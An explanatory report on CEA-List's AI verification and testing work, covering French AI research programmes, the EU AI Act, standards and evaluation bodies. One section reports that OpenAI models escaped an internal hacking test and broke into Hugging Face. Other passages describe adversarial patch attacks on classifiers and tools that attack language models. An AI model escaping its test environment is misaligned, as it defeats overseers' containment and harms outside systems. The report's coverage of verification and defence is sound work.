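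Tests like these take little compute and work on networks of any size, since they only require running the network. They can also cover changes such as blur, which are hard to describe as a range of values for each pixel. But a network that classifies every weld as good would score perfectly on the blur test, and 95% stability on a sample does not rule out a dangerous failure on other inputs. CAISAR can run AIMOS alongside its provers, so users need to check whether a result comes from a proof or a test.

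### PARTICUL and the defence ministry's challenge

*PARTICUL* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2022) checks whether an image contains the parts one would expect. It trains small detectors to find patterns that recur across a set of images, such as a bird's head or a car's wheel, without anyone having to label the parts. On public collections of bird and car photographs, the detectors consistently picked out parts of the object.

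Each detector also produces a confidence score. PARTICUL records how strongly the detector normally responds, fits a bell curve to those responses and scores a new image by where its response falls on the curve. If the average response is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a response of 10 gives a confidence of 50%, and a response of 6 gives about 2%.

*Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023) uses this to flag unfamiliar images. One variant learns separate detectors for each class and averages only those for the class the network predicts. If the network classifies an image as a bus but the bus detectors find almost nothing, the confidence is low and the system can raise an alarm. The variant works less well when the network is inaccurate, because a wrong label on an ordinary image selects the wrong detectors.

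CEA-List combined PARTICUL with PyRAT for a French defence ministry challenge on securing AI. Its entry dealt with adversarial attacks, for example on image classifiers. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), PyRAT guards against imperceptible changes and PARTICUL against more visible ones, such as a patch stuck onto an object. On 30 April 2025, the jury honoured two of the more than ten participants, CEA-List and the company PRISM Eval, whose tools attack language models to find their weaknesses.

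Local robustness cannot usefully cover patches. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels alters only 25 of the 784 pixels in a small digit image, but it may turn them from black to white. A limit on each pixel's change that allowed this would allow every possible image, including genuine pictures of other digits. PARTICUL has no such limit, but it also offers no guarantee, and an attacker who knows how it works might design a patch that looks like a familiar part. The jury liked the combination enough to give it an award, but the ministry's announcement contains no detection rates, so the award doesn't show how many attacks it stops.

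Sources differ on who organised the challenge. The ministry and ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge* name the ministry's innovation agency (AID) and its cyber defence command (COMCYBER). CEA-List's *Awards and distinctions* credits AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, and lists only PyRAT as the winner. The ministry is the better authority on its own event, and it says AMIAD's experts sat on the jury.

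### Political bias in language models

The institute also studies language models, using experiments instead of proofs. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) tests whether a model's reading of a sentence depends on which politician it mentions. One example is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." The model must classify the sentence as positive, negative or neutral towards X, and its answer should be the same for any name. The test follows the same logic as AIMOS, but changes a name instead of adding blur.

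The researchers inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news and gave the resulting sentences to seven models in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million answers. They chose sentences that stay grammatical and do not become false when the name changes. For each sentence, they calculated the entropy of the answers, a measure of how mixed they are. Measured in bits, entropy is 0 if every name gets the same label and 1 if half the names get "positive" and half "neutral". A model's inconsistency is its average entropy over all sentences.

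All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models tended to classify sentences as more positive if the politician mentioned was from the left, centre-left or centre, and as less positive if the politician was from the right or far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. It was also stronger in the larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen than in the smaller ones, although larger models classified sentiment more accurately overall.

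Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented name that suggested the same gender, age and country. According to CEA-List, this halved the bias without harming performance. The models still rated women's names slightly higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names lower.

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because an invented name removes both a politician's party and everything else a model has learned about that person, including scandals, wars and convictions. The inconsistency is a defect in a sentiment classifier either way, but only part of it may be a preference for one side of politics. Most of the politicians were people Western media mention often, and the models, which included GPT-4o-mini, are now several generations old.

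### Models that hack

Testing single sentences is not enough to answer some questions about newer models. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Baba Aissa, *Rocambolesque*, 2026). On 6 August, in CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026), Cédric Gouy-Pailler, head of CEA-List's AI programme, discussed what the incident reveals about how AI works.

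The requirement "never leave the test environment" is easier to define than "recognise a pedestrian", but it covers a long series of actions and all the software around the model. PyRAT analyses a single pass through a network, so it could not prove that even a much smaller model meets this requirement. The barriers around the model are mostly ordinary software, which the institute's older methods can already analyse.

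## What part does CEA-List play in Confiance.ai, standards and French AI evaluation?

CEA-List mostly supplies tools and researchers to programmes that other bodies lead. The main exception is PEPR IA, the national AI research programme, which the CEA runs jointly with the CNRS and Inria. CEA-List is not a member of INESIA, France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI.

### Confiance.ai

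Confiance.ai was a French programme on building AI that manufacturers can rely on in critical products and services. It began in January 2021 with a four-year budget of €45 million, according to *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021), a press release from its first annual meeting. The money came from France 2030, the state's investment plan, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024).

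IRT SystemX, a technological research institute at Paris-Saclay, led the Confiance.ai programme. The CEA was one of 13 founding members, along with SystemX, Inria, the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and nine companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. Laboratories, start-ups and other companies joined later, bringing the total to nearly 50. In 2024, Juliette Mattioli of Thales chaired the steering committee and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chaired the executive committee.

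Confiance.ai's budget averages about €11 million a year for all the partners combined. That is less than a tenth of CEA-List's own annual budget, so Confiance.ai can only have funded a small part of the institute's work.

The partners started from six industrial problems, including inspecting welds, forecasting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs and preventing drone collisions. Their main output was an engineering method that describes what a team should do at each stage, from designing an AI system to monitoring it in use. It comes with a catalogue of software components in nine groups, including data management, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement. In March 2024 the partners opened the method and the open-source components to outsiders.

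Renault's weld inspection shows why a manufacturer might want such a method. The company knew that an AI system could check welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers hesitated to use one for checks done by a human operator, especially on critical welds. The partners evaluated the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring, which IRT SystemX describes as the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. Air Liquide used the programme's work to count gas bottles at night and in bad weather. It removed raindrops and snowflakes from the images and made night scenes look like day, and the counting model reached a precision above 98% without retraining. SystemX doesn't give the earlier precision, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

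CEA-List's clearest contribution is its testing tool AIMOS. The programme's first components also included an evaluation of neural network robustness, but the 2021 press release does not credit it to any partner. It could have come from CEA-List or from Numalis, a company in the programme that sells formal verification tools for AI.

### After the programme

Confiance.ai ended in late 2024, and the European Trustworthy AI Association, founded in 2025, is now responsible for maintaining its method and software. SystemX co-founded the association "alongside major industrial players", according to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, which does not list the other members, so it is unclear whether the CEA is one of them.

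SystemX also leads a new research project called CSIA (French for "Trust in AI Systems"). It will run for 48 months and extend the method to generative AI and to hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or symbolic reasoning. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) lists nine partners: Naval Group, Octopize, Safenai, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, the aerospace research centre ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and SystemX. The CEA was not a partner at the launch in June 2026, and neither were Airbus and Renault, the two companies whose systems CEA-List tested with AIMOS. The project is open to new members.

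The planned applications only partly suit CEA-List's provers. One is a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, which is far beyond what PyRAT can verify. Another plans routes for ships using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. PyRAT might be able to check such a network if it has only a few inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do.

### What proofs and tests could add under the AI Act

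The partners in both programmes wanted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Some are for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval under EU law, such as many medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The new date for products is a year later than the one CSIA's partners were working towards when they started.

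Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Providers must also describe their tests and results in technical documentation. They then assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, but an outside body checks it for many products.

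The Act does not require formal proofs, but a manufacturer could include one in the documentation as evidence of robustness. In a test on 100 CIFAR-100 photographs, PyRAT proved the network robust on 32 and found counterexamples for 12, so the number of robust images is between 32 and 88. A manufacturer that had only attacked the network could report that 88 images withstood the attacks, but this would not establish a lower limit on how many are robust.

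However, a proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Local robustness depends on ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel, and the Act sets no value for it. A manufacturer could choose an ε so small that nearly every image passes. An assessor would have to ask why the manufacturer thinks that value reflects the dust, glare or tampering the system will meet in use.

Tests can cover such conditions more directly. If a tester draws 3,000 images at random from the blurred images a camera is likely to produce, and the network handles all of them correctly, the failure rate on such images is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, if n random tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at the same confidence. This limit is easy to compare with a threshold set in advance, but it does not protect against an attacker who looks for the rare failures.

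The institute's political-bias study suggests another use, in testing recruitment systems, which are high-risk. A tester could swap the names on otherwise identical applications, and if the ranking changed, that would expose one form of discrimination.

The AI Act does not directly regulate many of the systems on which CEA-List has demonstrated its tools. Aircraft, trains and cars have their own safety laws, and the Act's high-risk requirements affect them only through later rules made under those laws. A system that inspects welds in a factory is probably not high-risk, unless it is also a safety component. For Airbus, whether aviation authorities accept a proof matters more than the AI Act. EUROCAE and SAE write the relevant aviation standards, and CSIA's partners plan to align their method with that work.

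### Standards

Standards could settle some of the questions the Act leaves open, including how to choose and justify ε. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, develops the standards that support the Act. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Delays in this work were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

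The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, the kind of analysis that PyRAT performs. Following an ISO standard does not in itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

Little public information is available about CEA-List's part in this work. Experts usually join these committees through national standards bodies, and the published standards don't name the people who drafted them. IRT SystemX says that Confiance.ai takes an active part in recommending standards, and that in 2022 the programme signed an agreement with VDE, a German technology association, to create a French-German label for responsible AI. SystemX also credits itself with "a key role" in developing European standards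 for assessing AI components. These accounts cover the programme and SystemX, which leads it, so they don't establish whether CEA-List's researchers helped draft ISO/IEC 24029 or contributed to the work of JTC 21.

The institute's research is relevant to standards. For example, work on rounding in PyRAT shows that a standard should specify whether a proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic or as it runs on the device. But a committee can use published research without the researchers taking part.

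### The national research programme

The CEA co-leads PEPR IA, a programme of more fundamental research. The government entrusted the programme to the CEA, the CNRS and Inria in a letter of 14 December 2022 and gave them two months to set it up, according to LRI's *PEPR IA*. They launched it on 25 March 2024 with €73 million from France 2030 over six years. Each body supplies a programme director, and François Terrier is the CEA's, according to CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)*.

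The programme has nine projects and more than 50 research teams, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). If 50 teams shared the money equally, each would have about €240,000 a year, enough for a few researchers. The projects cover three themes: AI that uses little energy or runs on small devices, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematics behind AI. CEA-List works on the first theme through Aidge and on trustworthy AI through its verification tools.

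One of the projects, SAIF (Safe AI through Formal Methods), is particularly close to the institute's work. It aims to adapt formal methods to machine learning. Large networks and vague requirements make this difficult, as they do for PyRAT and CAISAR. CEA's announcement does not list the nine projects or their division of tasks, so it does not show what CEA-List does in SAIF. The CEA co-leads PEPR IA but does not necessarily lead each project within it.

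### INESIA and the evaluation of advanced AI

The government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025. The SGDSN (the general secretariat for defence and national security) and the DGE (the finance ministry's directorate for enterprise) steer it. Its founding members are ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency), Inria, LNE (the national testing laboratory) and PEReN (a state centre of expertise on digital regulation). According to LNE (2025), INESIA's tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, help secure advanced models, and support regulation.

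INESIA has no legal personality. It is a common strategy for existing organisations, and it represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes. In the interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, Inria's representatives, Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, say that Inria had already been working on these subjects with the other three members for over a year, and had had agreements with them for longer. The government gave official form to an existing group, which may explain why CEA-List is not a member despite its experience. LNE, which also joined Confiance.ai, says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

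CEA-List takes part in a national programme on AI evaluation and security, where it works on cybersecurity, system safety and bias in generative AI, according to its scientific report for 2025. These subjects go beyond formal verification, and the institute could contribute experiments like its study of political bias in language models.

This may be the programme that Inria launched in September 2026. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a CNRS information service, gives its budget as €13.5 million and its purpose as evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The government's website, info.gouv.fr, had earlier announced a programme on evaluating advanced AI. CEA-List's report covers the year before Inria's launch, but it could still be describing the same programme, since researchers may have begun work before the launch.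 PEPR IA's leaders, for example, received their instructions 15 months before they launched it.

The subjects are similar enough that the two programmes are probably the same. But LaLIST's notice mentions neither the CEA nor INESIA, so the link is unconfirmed, as are CEA-List's tasks and its share of the money. If they are the same, CEA-List is contributing to a programme that Inria leads, and how the two divide the work would be a practical example of what Hcéres wanted the CEA and Inria to clarify.

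INESIA released its first publications on 7 December 2026, almost two years after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article presents AI safety as a field where France hopes to have influence, although it is far behind the United States and China in building models.

### ARIANE and the changes at the finance ministry

On 1 January 2027, a French AI "authority" called ARIANE, which is easy to confuse with INESIA, will replace DINUM, the directorate in charge of the state's digital systems. ARIANE will be responsible for the administration's own use of AI and digital tools. A decree of 26 November 2026 allows its director to make shared tools compulsory for ministries, according to SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026). A ministry can obtain a temporary exemption if a shared tool does not meet its security, confidentiality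 or availability needs.

DINUM was neither a member of INESIA nor one of the two bodies that steer it, so replacing DINUM leaves INESIA's structure unchanged. INESIA and ARIANE will be connected through ANSSI, whose security rules form part of ARIANE's technical doctrine. They could also work on related problems. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (3 December 2026) set rules for civil servants who develop software with AI agents. Developers must isolate the environment in which an agent runs, never rely solely on instructions to the AI for security, and run automated checks on code written with AI, with stronger guarantees for critical code. Frama-C could provide such guarantees for programs in C, but most administrative software uses other languages.

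A reorganisation at the finance ministry could affect INESIA more directly. In *Création de la « Direction de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique »* (June 2026), Delpech criticised the ministry's new directorate for AI and digital affairs as another layer of bureaucracy. The ministry's DGE helps to steer INESIA, and it is not yet clear whether the new directorate will take over that role.
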